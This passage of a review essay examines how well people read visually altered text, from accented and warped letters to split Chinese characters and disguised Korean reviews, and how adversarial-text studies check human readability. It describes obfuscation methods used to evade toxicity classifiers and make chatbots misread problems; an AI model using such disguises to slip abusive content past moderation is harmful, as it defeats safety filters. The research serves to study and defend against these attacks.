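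Accents lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7% for words and from 93.7% to 92.2% for pseudowords. These drops of 1.3 and 1.5 percentage points are practically the same, and the accents did not slow people down on either words or pseudowords. People answered more than 50 milliseconds faster for words than for pseudowords, so knowing the word clearly helped them with the task, but it did not noticeably reduce the drop in accuracy caused by the accents. Duñabeitia and colleagues take this as evidence for tolerant letter detectors.

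The choice of letters did not follow Reicher's rule. "Umigo" isn't a Spanish word, so someone who remembered seeing "amigo" could choose A without noticing that letter. This should have made accents less harmful in words, but they did as much harm there as in pseudowords, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion much. A bigger problem is that people made so few errors in any condition that a modest benefit of feedback would have been hard to see.

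The result helps explain why readers in the VIPER experiment copied accented sentences almost as accurately as clean ones. Those readers had whole English sentences to help them, but the Spanish speakers did nearly as well with accented pseudowords. An accent leaves the letter underneath intact, and people seem to recognise it mostly by sight. Duñabeitia and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, without pseudowords, in which accents slowed readers by 11 milliseconds for French words such as "chēval" and 7 milliseconds for English ones such as "clóck".

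In *Examining Letter Detector Tolerance through Offset Letter Halves*, Perea, Romero-Ortells and colleagues (2023) cut each string of letters in half horizontally and moved the lower half to the left or right, which broke the strokes and created corners that normal letters don't have. Two groups of 78 Spanish speakers did a lexical decision task with 81 common words, 81 rare words and 162 pseudowords, all six letters long.

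A shift of one millimetre slowed people by about 5 milliseconds, with no reliable difference between common and rare words. This is again evidence for tolerant detectors. A shift of 1.5 millimetres slowed people by 13 milliseconds for common words and only 6 for rare ones, the opposite of what feedback predicts. Perea and colleagues suggest that people may recognise common words partly by their overall form, which the shift disrupts. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and they advise caution because the difference was small. Its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13 milliseconds, so the true difference may be close to zero.

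### What a prime can test in 50 milliseconds

In these experiments, people had plenty of time to look at the distorted string. To find out what happens in the first moments, researchers use masked priming. A mask appears on the screen for about half a second, followed by a string called the prime for about 50 milliseconds. A clearly printed target word then replaces the prime so quickly that people generally can't identify what came before. They decide whether the target is a word, and do so faster if the prime was the same word:

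priming effect = T(unrelated prime) − T(identical prime).

Fifty milliseconds is too short for anyone to work through a strange word letter by letter and check a guess, so any speedup from a distorted prime must come from fast, automatic processing. Masked priming therefore tests a different ability from the VIPER task, where readers had unlimited time to think about each sentence. A word in Fraktur might have no priming effect and still be readable after ten seconds of thought.

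Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012), in *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, used this method with the distorted text that websites use to check that visitors are human. Twenty-four French speakers saw words from such tests as primes for 50 milliseconds each. The distorted primes sped up responses considerably, though less than primes in normal print did. People can evidently get a lot of information from distorted letters before they have time to puzzle over them, but the experiment did not test whether feedback contributes.

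Fernández-López, Solaja and colleagues (2024), in *Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition*, tested this by comparing common and rare words. Their 240 Spanish speakers did two tasks with normal and warped primes. One was lexical decision. In the other, matching, people saw a word in lower case and then decided whether the target was the same word, which they could do by comparing letters without recognising the word.

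| Task | Words | Priming, normal print | Priming, warped print | Priming lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | Common | 32 ms | 23 ms | 9 ms |
| Lexical decision | Rare | 46 ms | 19 ms | 27 ms |
| Matching | Common | 76 ms | 36 ms | 40 ms |
| Matching | Rare | 74 ms | 34 ms | 40 ms |

In lexical decision, warping the prime reduced priming much less for common words than for rare ones, as expected if lexical feedback is at work. The reduction was the same for common and rare words in the matching task. Fernández-López and colleagues conclude that feedback helps readers identify distorted letters very early, at least when the task requires them to recognise words.

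They also argue that extra attention can't easily explain the result, because the targets were in clear print and the primes disappeared almost at once. This makes the finding hard to explain with a model in which information flows only upwards.

The evidence for feedback is weaker than the contrast between 9 and 27 milliseconds suggests. Warped primes alone provide little evidence of it, since they sped up responses to common words by 23 milliseconds and to rare words by 19. Most of the contrast arises because normal primes helped rare words more than common ones. Feedback remains a reasonable explanation, though, because common words kept 72% of their priming when the primes were warped, compared with 41% for rare words.

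### Digits and letters that look like other letters

Internet users sometimes replace letters with digits that look like them, as in M4T3R14L. In 2008, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras found that this string primed MATERIAL almost as well as the word itself did. M5T6R28L, whose digits don't resemble the letters they replace, was a much weaker prime.

In *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013) asked whether visually similar letters work as well in primes as visually similar digits. In a lexical decision task, 37 students saw primes for 40 milliseconds, followed by seven-letter English words.

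| Prime for "abandon" | Example | Response time | Gain over an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | ABANDON | 504 ms | 53 ms |
| Similar digits | 484NDON | 509 ms | 48 ms |
| Similar letters | HRHNDON | 519 ms | 38 ms |
| Dissimilar letters | DWDNDON | 527 ms | 30 ms |
| Dissimilar digits | 676NDON | 530 ms | 27 ms |
| Unrelated word | PRODUCT | 557 ms | 0 ms |

People were 21 milliseconds faster with similar digits than with dissimilar ones. For letters, the difference was only 8 milliseconds and could be due to chance. Kinoshita and colleagues attribute this to competition between letters. The shape H matches the letter H best, so it counts as evidence against A, whereas 4 is not a letter and the letter it matches best is A.

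This supports Eger and colleagues' suggestion that ICES text was harder to read because some of its substitutes were different letters. By contrast, English readers don't associate the Cyrillic э with another letter, and they may read it as a reversed e.

However, the experiment depends on H resembling A as much as 4 does, and the test of this was weak. Kinoshita and colleagues showed people single characters for 40 milliseconds and had them choose between two answers. The error rates were between 41% and 44%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in similarity.

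In other experiments, similar letters did help. In one described in *Breaking the boundaries* (Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet, 2023), "obiect" primed OBJECT about as well as "object" did, and better than "obaect" did. An i differs from a j only in its tail, a much smaller change than turning an A into an H. "Obiect" also has only one wrong letter, compared with three in HRHNDON. Competition from the wrong letter may matter less when the shapes are very close and the rest of the word is intact.

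Fernández-López, Perea and Marcet's experiments used a glyph readers had never seen, an i joined to the next letter. In 30 Spanish speakers, "virtual" with a joined i and r worked as well as the normal word, and about 10 milliseconds better than "vrtual". In a second experiment with 20 people, the joined form had no reliable advantage over "vitual". Readers apparently recognised the i in the new shape at once, but perhaps not the r.

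Whether a similar letter helps also depends on which letters a reader has to tell apart. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) showed this with nonword strings such as ABI in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition*. Forty-seven students saw a string for one second, then a prime for 40 milliseconds, and decided whether a target matched the string. For one group, the nonmatching targets contained the same letters as the similar primes, such as HRL, so these students had to distinguish H from A. Similar primes helped them no more than dissimilar ones such as DWG. For the other group, the nonmatching targets contained only C, Z, E and Y, and students responded 30 milliseconds faster after similar primes than after dissimilar ones.

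Kinoshita and colleagues explain the difference by treating reading as a decision, in which people judge how well each possible letter fits the shape compared with the alternatives they have to consider. A fixed degree of tolerance can't explain the difference, because the letters looked the same to both groups. Lexical feedback can't either, because there were no words.

### Why the results conflict

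The experiments on accents and on warped primes may conflict because they damaged the letters to different degrees. Accents lowered readers' accuracy by little more than one percentage point, so feedback had hardly anything to correct. Warping, by contrast, removed more than half of the priming for rare words.

Studies that Perea and colleagues review fit this explanation. Rotating each letter by 22.5 degrees made common and rare words equally, and only slightly, harder to read. Rotating them by 67.5 degrees had a much larger effect, especially on rare words. Similarly, handwriting that is hard to read affects rare words more than common ones. The letters shifted by 1.5 millimetres remain an exception, since the shift affected common words more.

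Fernández-López and colleagues' participants showed signs of feedback when they had to recognise words, but not when they could do the task by comparing letters. Reading a message requires recognising words, so lexical decision is a better guide to ordinary reading than letter comparison.

A reader can therefore probably recognise most of ḃáńḱ from the shapes alone. 𝔟𝔞𝔫𝔨 is more like the badly distorted words, so knowing English should help more with it. This is an inference from other kinds of distortion, where the effects were only a few hundredths of a second. Someone who has never seen a Fraktur k may take much longer than that to identify it.

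### One strange letter, three readers

To predict what people will read, we don't need to settle how the brain combines shapes with knowledge of words. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the odds for "brunch" and "branch", shows how a reader should combine them. Take the invented example of a strange letter before "in", and suppose the only possible words are "tin" and "kin". The writer meant "kin", but the letter looks slightly more like a t, as a Fraktur k may to an untrained reader. Let the likelihood of this shape be 0.5 if the letter is a t and 0.4 if it is a k. Then

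P(kin | shape) = 0.4 × P(kin) / [0.4 × P(kin) + 0.5 × P(tin)].

P(kin) and P(tin) are the prior probabilities, which express how strongly the reader expects each word before looking at the letter.

| Reader | Prior for "kin" | Calculation | Probability of "kin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows no English | 0.5 | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.25) | 0.44 |
| Expects "tin" four times as often as "kin" | 0.2 | 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.40) | 0.17 |
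| Sees "next of _in" and knows the phrase | 0.999 | 0.3996 / (0.3996 + 0.0005) | 0.999 |

A reader who knows no English can judge only by the letter's shape, and slightly favours "tin" over "kin". Someone who knows that "tin" is the more common word favours this wrong answer more strongly. In the phrase "next of _in", the shape hardly matters. Even if it fitted t ten times as well as k, the probability of "kin" would still be about 0.99.

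Suppose a canned-fish shop calls itself "Next of Tin" and writes its name with the same strange letter. Anyone who knows the usual phrase will almost certainly read "Next of Kin" and miss the joke. The letter's shape would have to favour t over k by 999 to 1 just to make the two words equally probable, which a clear t in ordinary print can do but a doubtful letter can't.

Knowing the language therefore helps people read messages with expected wording, but can mislead them when the wording is unexpected. "Your parcel has arrived" is easy to read in look-alike letters because people have read the sentence so often. They might misread an unusual surname in the same letters as a more common one and never notice.

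### Native and second-language readers

People who read English as a second language usually know fewer words and phrases, so they should get less help from context. To test this, researchers could show native and second-language readers the same altered words and pseudowords. If knowledge of English matters, the native readers' advantage should be larger for the words than for the pseudowords. No published study seems to have done this with look-alike letters.

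The closest evidence comes from *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* by Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues (2010). They had at least 1,100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers type out distorted text from 13 websites and services, and asked for their native language. Some tests used English words, one used pseudowords, and the others used letters or digits that did not form words.

| Source of the test | Content | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Extra time |
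|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | Two words from scanned books | 9.4 s | 12.8 s | 36% |
| Slashdot | One English word | 6.2 s | 8.3 s | 34% |
| Google | One pseudoword | 8.0 s | 10.4 s | 30% |
| captchas.net | Six unrelated letters | 7.0 s | 8.7 s | 24% |
| eBay | Six digits | 6.7 s | 7.5 s | 12% |

Non-native speakers were slower even with eBay's digits, so part of the gap must have causes other than knowledge of English, such as slower typing. Across the ten tests without words or pseudowords, they needed 19% more time on average. The gap was clearly larger for English words. It was almost as large for Google's pseudowords, which suggests that native speakers benefited from knowing usual English spelling patterns as well as particular words.

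Accuracy differed less, but in the same direction. Native speakers solved an estimated 77.2% of the reCAPTCHA tests and non-native speakers 73.8%, while both groups reached 93.5% on eBay's. Bursztein and colleagues estimated these rates from how often three people gave the same answer, because they didn't know the correct solutions.

These figures don't separate reading from typing. A native speaker can remember an English word as a unit and type it without looking back, and would have the same advantage if the word were in clear print. There was no condition with undistorted text to show how much of the gap came from the distortion. The websites also distorted their text in different ways, so the words and digits may have differed in distortion as well as content.

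Two other comparisons are less direct. *Holistic Processing of Words Modulated by Reading Experience* compares native and second-language readers of English on words and pseudowords, some with misaligned parts, but the letters kept their normal shapes. Keller and colleagues used altered text but tested too few non-native speakers to settle the question.

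## Readers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean: knowing the script and knowing the word

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people read an alphabet they had used since childhood, so researchers could vary how much the words helped but not how well readers knew the letters.

Readers of altered text use at least three kinds of knowledge. They use knowledge of the script to recognise a letter or character in different shapes, knowledge of words to know which combinations of letters exist, and knowledge of the topic to judge which words the writer is likely to use. How much they rely on each kind varies greatly among the ways people alter text in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

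### Taking a Chinese character apart

Many Chinese characters are made up of smaller characters. For example, 加 ("add") has 力 ("strength") on the left and 口 ("mouth") on the right. A writer can disguise 加 by typing the two parts in a row, as 力口. The computer then stores the code points for 力 and 口 instead of the one for 加, but a reader sees almost the same strokes, a little further apart.

A writer can also imitate the parts with symbols from another script. The Japanese katakana letters カ ("ka") and ロ ("ro") look very much like 力 and 口, so カロ resembles 加 too. The same method works for characters with three parts, such as 滩 ("beach"), which becomes 氵又隹 if the writer only splits it, or ミヌ隹 if the writer also replaces two of the parts with katakana.

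*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the spelling 力口 "decomposition" and the spelling カロ "cross-script substitution". It tests whether language models still recognise abusive Chinese comments after such changes.

Decomposition loses the arrangement of the parts. 另 ("other") has 口 on top of 力, and the rarer character 叻 has 口 to the left of 力, so both become 口力. Readers also have to notice that the parts belong together, since 口 and 力 are ordinary characters that can appear next to each other in a sentence.

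### Two readers and 572 altered characters

Wang and colleagues hired two undergraduates to check that people could still read their altered characters. Each student saw 572 altered forms without surrounding text and gave the original character for each. Together they made ten mistakes in 1,144 answers (99.13% correct), and they never both missed the same form.

The score is high partly because the researchers compiled their list of substitutions by hand and kept a substitution only if they judged by eye that a reader could still recover the original. The 99.13% therefore shows that two more readers agreed with them, not how many of all the possible alterations people can read.

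The paper gives an example of what the selection excludes. 小肚鸡肠, literally "small belly, chicken guts", means "narrow-minded". A mild decomposition, 小月土又鸟肠, splits the two middle characters. An extreme version also splits 肠, whose right half is not a character in normal use. Wang and colleagues say that readers have difficulty identifying the phrase in this form. This is their own judgement, but it is plausible, because readers can't recognise a fragment as a familiar character if it never occurs alone.

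They also used BGE-M3, a program that measures how similar two texts are, to score three altered versions of a sentence containing this phrase. The mild decomposition scored 0.67, a cross-script version 0.58 and the extreme version 0.54. The cross-script version's score is closer to that of the extreme version, which readers struggle with, than to that of the mild one, so the score is a poor guide to what people can read.

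The students saw the characters one at a time, so they had no phrase to help them, which made the task harder. Someone who knows the idiom can guess the middle of 小月土又鸟肠 from its two ends. But the students also knew that each form stood for exactly one character, which made the task easier. A reader of the whole string has to work out that 月 goes with 土 and 又 with 鸟, although each of the four is also a character on its own ("moon", "earth", "again" and "bird").

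Reading these characters "without context" still requires knowledge of the language, because nobody can get from 力口 to 加 without having learned 加. The test is therefore closer to the single altered words in LEGIT than to a Fraktur 𝔨 on its own. Both students evidently knew the script well, so the result doesn't show how well people who know it less would do. A beginner in Japanese who has learned katakana but few Chinese characters would read カロ as "karo" and not recognize 加.

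### Whether imitation is easier to read than splitting

In a separate test, the two students compared 200 pairs, each made up of a cross-script and a decomposed version of the same text. They could choose either version, call the pair a tie or reject both. Wang and colleagues counted a pair for one method if at least one student chose it and neither chose the other. By this rule, 148 pairs counted for cross-script substitution, 20 for decomposition and 32 for neither.

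A version could therefore win a pair with one student's vote, as long as the other student did not choose the opposite version. The students agreed moderately on whether to prefer the cross-script version, with a kappa of 0.414, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The preference is still lopsided enough to take seriously for these two readers.

The recovery scores seem to support it, at 100% for cross-script forms and 99.08% for decomposed ones. However, very few of the 572 forms can have been cross-script. If all ten mistakes were on decomposed forms and made up 0.92% of the answers to them, there were about

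10 / 0.0092 ≈ 1,087

such answers, or roughly 543 forms, which leaves only about 30 cross-script ones. Sixty correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, so they can't show that cross-script forms are easier.

The 12 language models did worse on the versions the students preferred when they received the comments as text. Wang and colleagues looked at comments that a model had classified correctly before they were altered. On a balanced set of comments, the models still classified 83.6% of these correctly after decomposition, but only 76.2% after cross-script substitution. When the models that accept images were given pictures of the same text, the order reversed, with 78.1% for decomposition and 80.7% for cross-script substitution. This makes sense if the likeness between カ and 力 is more useful to a system that receives the characters as images. The comparison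 with people is loose because the models classified comments as abusive or not, and the students did not.

### Idioms that readers know by heart

The students had no phrase to help them, but readers in another test could rely on phrases they had probably known since school. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters in two horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters into new shapes. They report that ten native readers identified 100% of the idioms, while none of the nine models tested got more than 5.2% exactly right.

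Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues call people's accuracy "near-perfect", so the 100% may be rounded. It is hard to say how much of that accuracy came from recognising the characters' shapes. One of the idioms is 滥竽充数, about an incompetent musician who makes up the numbers in an orchestra. Its second character, 竽, names an ancient wind instrument that few people today read about outside the idiom. Anyone who recognises the other three characters can supply it without seeing it.

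Like the VIPER experiment, this one had no comparison without that help, such as four unrelated characters cut up in the same way. The result therefore shows only that knowing both the script and the idioms is enough to read the cut-up characters.

### One shape between ソ and ン

The Japanese katakana letters ソ ("so") and ン ("n") differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. In *Shape vs. Context*, Haraguchi (2026) blended them into shapes that could be either letter and compared how people read these shapes alone and inside words.

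To make the blends, Haraguchi trained a neural network on 364 fonts to describe a picture of a character with 32 numbers and to redraw it from them. Write z(ソ) and z(ン) for the numbers that describe the two letters. A blend is then

z = (1 − α) · z(ソ) + α · z(ン),

where α runs from 0 for a pure ソ to 1 for a pure ン. The network turned 15 evenly spaced blends back into pictures.

Thirty people saw every blend in ten fonts, one character at a time, and chose between the two letters. The share who chose ン rose smoothly with α and reached nearly 100% at the last blend. At α = 0.429, the seventh of the 15 blends, people were split about evenly.

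Haraguchi then used this most ambiguous shape as a letter in words, showed them to about 390 people and collected roughly 30 answers for each word. Six words needed a ソ, including ピカソ ("Picasso") and ソファ ("sofa"), and six needed a ン, including ワイン ("wine") and ライオン ("lion"). People chose a reading of the whole word from a list. For ワイン with the ambiguous last letter, for example, they could choose "wine", the meaningless ワイソ ("waiso") or "other".

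Most people read the shape as ソ in words that needed a ソ and as ン in words that needed a ン, though a few still chose ソ in the ン words. The shape was the same each time, so a slight lean in how it was drawn can't explain both results. Each set of six words drew about 180 answers, and with that many, chance would typically move an even split by only about four percentage points.

Bayes' rule implies that knowing the word should help most when a shape fits ソ and ン equally well. A clear ン in place of the final ソ in ピカソ should look like a misprint to many readers, though they would still know the writer meant Picasso.

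People may have picked "wine" because it was the only real word on the list. The experiment therefore can't show whether lexical feedback changed how the letter looked to them or they inferred which letter it was afterwards.

### How two models read the same shape

Haraguchi gave the same tasks to two models that can read images, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked each about every picture ten times.

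| Where the ambiguous shape appeared | People | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | ン about half the time | ン about 40% of the time | Never ン |
| In a word that needs ソ | Mainly ソ | Mainly ソ | Slightly more ン |
| In a word that needs ン | Mostly ン, some ソ | Almost always ン | Mostly ン, some ソ |

Oddly, GPT-5.1 called the shape ソ every time it appeared alone, but leaned towards ン in words such as ピカソ, where ン doesn't make a word. Gemini-2.5-Flash differed from people in the opposite way, reading the shape as ン more consistently than they did in words that needed ン. So a model that differs from people may be using context either less or more than they do.

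Six longer words contained both letters, such as パソコン ("pasokon", a personal computer). Haraguchi used each word twice, once with the ambiguous shape in place of the ソ and once in place of the ン. Readers could then compare the ambiguous shape with a clear example of the other letter in the same word, a clue based on shape rather than vocabulary. With this clue, neither model differed reliably from people when the ambiguous shape replaced ソ. Both still differed when it replaced ン, though Gemini's difference was barely significant (p = 0.048).

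To separate the two sources of help, Haraguchi proposes repeating the test with pseudowords. A shuffled パソコン, for example, would still contain a clear ン for comparison but would no longer be a word.

### Korean reviews that translation software gets wrong

Hangul, the Korean alphabet, groups its letters into blocks, one for each syllable. The block 한, for example, contains ㅎ (h), ㅏ (a) and ㄴ (n). Writers can therefore change the look of a word in many ways while keeping most of its letters or its sound.

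In *Trkic G00gle*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied Korean travellers who make such changes in reviews of holiday accommodation so that other Koreans can understand them but foreign hosts, who rely on translation software, cannot. Several interviewees feared that hosts would have honest criticism removed.

In normal spelling, one review that Kim and colleagues wrote for an experiment includes the phrase 가격은 저렴하고 ("the price is cheap and"). The altered version, 가교근저하렴고, spells the first word roughly as it sounds but with one vowel changed, swaps the two middle syllables of the second word, and drops the space. By accident, it contains the words for "bridge" (가교), "muscle" (근) and "lowering" (저하). Google's translation began "It is good to have a lowering of the bridge muscle."

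The software found real words in the string, but the wrong ones. A Korean reader can find the same words, but knows that the text is a review of a place to stay, where a comment about the price is likely and one about muscles is not. Knowing the topic corrects a mistake here that knowing the words alone would allow.

Readers need little help from the topic to understand another alteration in the same set of reviews. It turns 나오고 ("come out and", said of insects) into 낣옯곫 by adding the same two consonants to the bottom of each block. People who know the word can ignore the additions, but someone who has just learned Hangul would recognise every letter and try to pronounce them all.

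Sometimes the letters are all ordinary ones, but the reader still has to know how the Korean word sounds to understand the text. Cho and Kim (2021) give the example "진짜 the love네요" in *Google-trickers, Yaminjeongeum, and Leetspeak*, a classification of deliberately altered Korean. Spoken with a Korean accent, "the love" sounds like the stem of the word for "dirty", so the sentence means "It's really dirty". A host who sees the English words will probably take them as praise.

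### What Korean readers managed

Kim and colleagues asked 20 people to rewrite the study's altered reviews in standard Korean, and report that all 20 did so without difficulty. They give no error rates or reading times, so this is a weaker measurement than the English recovery tasks.

A larger experiment suggests that the reading took some effort. Kim and colleagues divided 180 Koreans aged 21 to 43, all of whom had used Airbnb, into six groups. Each group saw a positive, negative or mixed review in either normal or altered spelling. People rated the altered reviews as less informative, although the difference was reliable only for mixed reviews. Some complained that the text was uncomfortable to read or hard to understand. Participants were still more inclined to trust altered reviews that contained criticism, partly because the writer had gone to so much trouble.

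Real hosts found the altered reviews much harder to read. The researchers collected 87 of these reviews, 61 of which had a reply from the host. In 23 replies the host said the review was hard to understand, and in another 25 the host responded warmly, typically to compliments that reviewers had left in normal spelling. Unlike the Korean readers, who knew both the script and the words, these hosts presumably knew neither.

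In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely how well Korean readers read altered text. They altered each sentence in two to four ways, out of a set of 17, and had three native speakers restore 500 of the results. Two scores, each out of 100, compare each answer with the original. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close they are in meaning, and chrF counts the short runs of characters they share.

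| Who restored the sentences | BERTScore | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Three native speakers, average | 95.64 | 82.13 |
| GPT-4.1, after five examples | 87.22 | 52.62 |
| Qwen2.5, trained on altered sentences | 77.90 | 36.32 |

The readers did far better than either model, but the scores are hard to translate into a share of correct words. BERTScore stays high even for bad answers, and one untrained model reached 60.60 with a chrF of only 7.64. chrF falls quickly because one wrong character stops every run of characters that contains it from matching. It also drops when an answer has the right meaning in different words. A chrF of 82 therefore doesn't mean that people got 18% of the characters wrong.

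Only three of the 17 alterations depend on visual likeness. One replaces a block with a similar-looking one, which turns 멍멍이 ("doggy") into 댕댕이. Another uses symbols from other scripts, and the third turns the text upside down, so 눈물 ("tears") becomes 룸곡. Lee and colleagues applied sound-based changes much more often and don't give the readers' scores for each kind. Symbols from other scripts and rotation were among the hardest for Qwen2.5 to undo, but people may find different ones hard.

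The readers were probably better at this than most Koreans. The three non-expert evaluators listed in the paper were doctoral students in computer science or artificial intelligence who had used online communities every day for 10 to 13 years. People with that background have seen 댕댕이 many times and know it as a word, so they don't have to decipher it.

Some disguises depend almost entirely on such experience. Cho and Kim list 숲튽훈, a joking name for the singer Kim Jang-hoon. His name is normally spelled 김장훈 in Hangul, and it becomes 金長훈 when the first two syllables are written in Chinese characters. The joke replaces those characters with similar-looking Hangul blocks, 숲 for 金 and 튽 for 長. A reader who has never seen it has to notice the likeness, know that Koreans pronounce 金長 as "Kim Jang", and have heard of the singer. Someone who knows only Hangul will read the first block as the ordinary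 word for "forest". Cho and Kim did not measure how many readers understand their examples.

### Varying what readers know

Only Haraguchi changed how much help readers got from words, and none of these studies compared readers who knew the script to different degrees.

| Study | What people read | Knowledge of the script | Help from words | Help from the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Single altered characters | Not varied | No surrounding words | None |
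| Zhang and colleagues | Four-character idioms | Not varied | Always present | None |
| Haraguchi | A letter alone or in a word | Not varied | Varied | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Accommodation reviews | Not varied | Always present | Always present |
| Lee and colleagues | Altered sentences | Not varied | Always present | Not varied |

Korean would suit an experiment that separates knowing the script from knowing the words, because an adult can learn Hangul in a few days but needs years to learn the vocabulary. Beginners and native speakers could both read strings such as 낣옯곫 and pseudowords altered in the same way. If native speakers still did better on the pseudowords, that would suggest that long practice with the letters helps.

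Researchers could use the spelling カロ for 加 to test whether knowing an extra script can make look-alike text harder to read. Chinese and Japanese readers both know 加, 力 and 口, but usually only the Japanese readers know katakana. To them, カロ is also the first half of カロリー ("calorie"), while Chinese readers have no competing reading to suppress. Japanese readers might therefore take longer to see 加 in it, much as English readers got less help from an H in place of an A than from a 4.

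## How studies of text attacks check that people can still read the text

Researchers who attack text systems only need to show that people still read the altered text as the original message, since they usually don't want to explain how reading works. To show this, they limit how many letters may change, require a minimum similarity to the original, judge the text themselves, or ask other people to read it.

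*Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) reviews how researchers judge altered text, starting from a scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2020. Under this scheme, an altered text may have to keep the original's meaning, be grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look as if a computer had changed it.

Tonni and colleagues print a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". A program that makes spelling errors changed "graced" to "gaced", which readers will probably take for a typing mistake and understand at once. A program that swaps synonyms produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", in which every word is legible but the meaning is lost.

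Morris and colleagues asked people whether sentences were real or computer-altered, and they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how often people noticed the changes, not whether they understood the sentences.

### Counting changes and scoring similarity

A limit on the number of changed letters is easy for a program to enforce, but it counts all changes as equally harmful. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022), people explained why they preferred some misspellings to others. They found "faiilure" easier to understand than "faioure", and "gaarbage" a more natural version of "garbage" than "garage", which is a different word. All four are one edit away from the intended word.

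A fixed limit on the number of changes also allows a larger share of the letters to be changed in a short text than in a long one. Five changes could affect 42% of the 12 letters in "It did not rain", but only 2% of the letters in a 240-letter comment.

Similarity scores compare whole texts. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, u for the original and v for the altered version, and often calculates their cosine similarity:

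cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Le and colleagues point out that such scores are unsuitable for altered letters, because the programs that produce the numbers learned from text that is mostly spelled correctly and rarely contains forms like "mor0ns".

People can also read text that gets a low similarity score. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) used 700 real tweets containing homoglyphs, which people had rewritten in ordinary letters. The average similarity between a disguised tweet and its rewritten version was only 0.53. A study that required a score of 0.8 would have rejected the typical tweet, although people had already read it. Scores based on pixels are closer to what readers see, but a pixel-based check can still reject a letter that nearly everyone recognises, such as the double-struck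 𝕜.

### When the researchers judge the text themselves

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* describes substituting characters in homework problems so that chatbots would misunderstand the problems. The researchers asked a chatbot whether it recognised a substitute character, but looked at the character themselves to judge whether a student would recognise it.

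One of their questions comes from a well-known puzzle about measuring water with an 8-gallon jug. The researchers changed the 8 to a 6 written with an unusual character. A chatbot still solved the puzzle for 8 gallons, though the researchers say any human would read the number as 6.

That may be true, but they already knew which digit they had written. A student who remembers the puzzle might be as strongly biased toward an 8 as the chatbot was, and nothing else in the sentence shows that the number has changed. They could easily have tested the claim by asking ten students to copy out the question.

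Outside experts don't know the answer in advance, but they may still give only an opinion. For *AIRRI* (2026), a project on text that people can read and machines can't, researchers interviewed four experts in typography, design and cognitive psychology. The experts recommended keeping the structure of the letters, making lines easy to follow and leaving enough contrast with the background. The design advice is sensible, but the experts discussed likely effects on reading speed and comprehension, which the interviews did not measure.

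Checking by eye is enough when the replacement has the same glyph as the original, as with the Cyrillic а in bаnk. It is least reliable for letters like 𝔨, because someone who has just chosen 𝔨 to stand for k can't see it as a new reader would.

### Spellings that real users wrote

Another approach is to collect alterations that people have used themselves. Le and colleagues extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings, such as "republikan", "diiirty" and "democRATs", from about 18 million sentences, many of them from social media and comment sections. The people who wrote these spellings presumably expected others to understand them.

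Spellings invented by software are often very different from those people write. Le and colleagues used several programs to generate altered forms of offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million comments on online news. Only 25 of about 19,000 forms from one program, VIPER, appeared there (0.13%), compared with 55.7% of the forms from their own collection. People rarely write like VIPER, but they may still be able to read its output, much of which consists of letters with ordinary accents.

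Le and colleagues also write that earlier attacks generally assumed, without checking, that the meaning was preserved. They unfairly include VIPER, whose designers had people type out the altered sentences.

The fact that people use a spelling is only indirect evidence that others can read it. If a spelling appears once, somebody wrote it, but the people who saw it may not have understood it. For Reddit, Le and colleagues counted only spellings that at least 50 different people had used. This is more convincing, since 50 people are unlikely to adopt a spelling that nobody understands.

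They also showed readers an original sentence beside two altered versions and asked which better preserved its meaning. One version used human spellings from their collection, and the other came from TextBugger, a program that imitates typing errors and swaps similar characters. The average preference for the human spellings was 0.82 among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 0.75 among professional annotators, where 0.5 would mean no preference. But because the readers could see the original, they didn't have to work out that "garage" stood for "garbage".

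*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 26,591 altered sentences from emails that tried to extort or trick people into paying in Bitcoin. The senders had mostly replaced vowels, as in "ßitcöı̆n". To prepare the data for training software, the researchers took out each altered word and wrote down its normal form, looking at the surrounding text only when the word alone was not enough. Recording how often they needed the surrounding text would have given a simple measure of how much context helps, but their aim was to build a dataset rather than to measure reading.

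### The survey in *When Vision Fails*

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of whether people can still read attacked text, a survey reported in *When Vision Fails*. Their attack adds accent-like marks to a sentence to cause mistakes in programs that process text as an image. They recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk with at least a US high school education, and kept 194 after removing six identical, poor-quality answers.

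The respondents first retyped five short sentences without the marks. Boucher and colleagues report accuracy for three of them, ignoring small differences in punctuation and capital letters. Accuracy ranged from 93.3% to 97.9%, so between 4 and 13 of the 194 people got each of these sentences wrong.

The respondents then saw 12 sentences and ticked the ones they considered toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Character-recognition software had already turned an image of each sentence back into text, which a program then classified.

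| Sentence, without the marks | Expected answer | People correct | Program correct |
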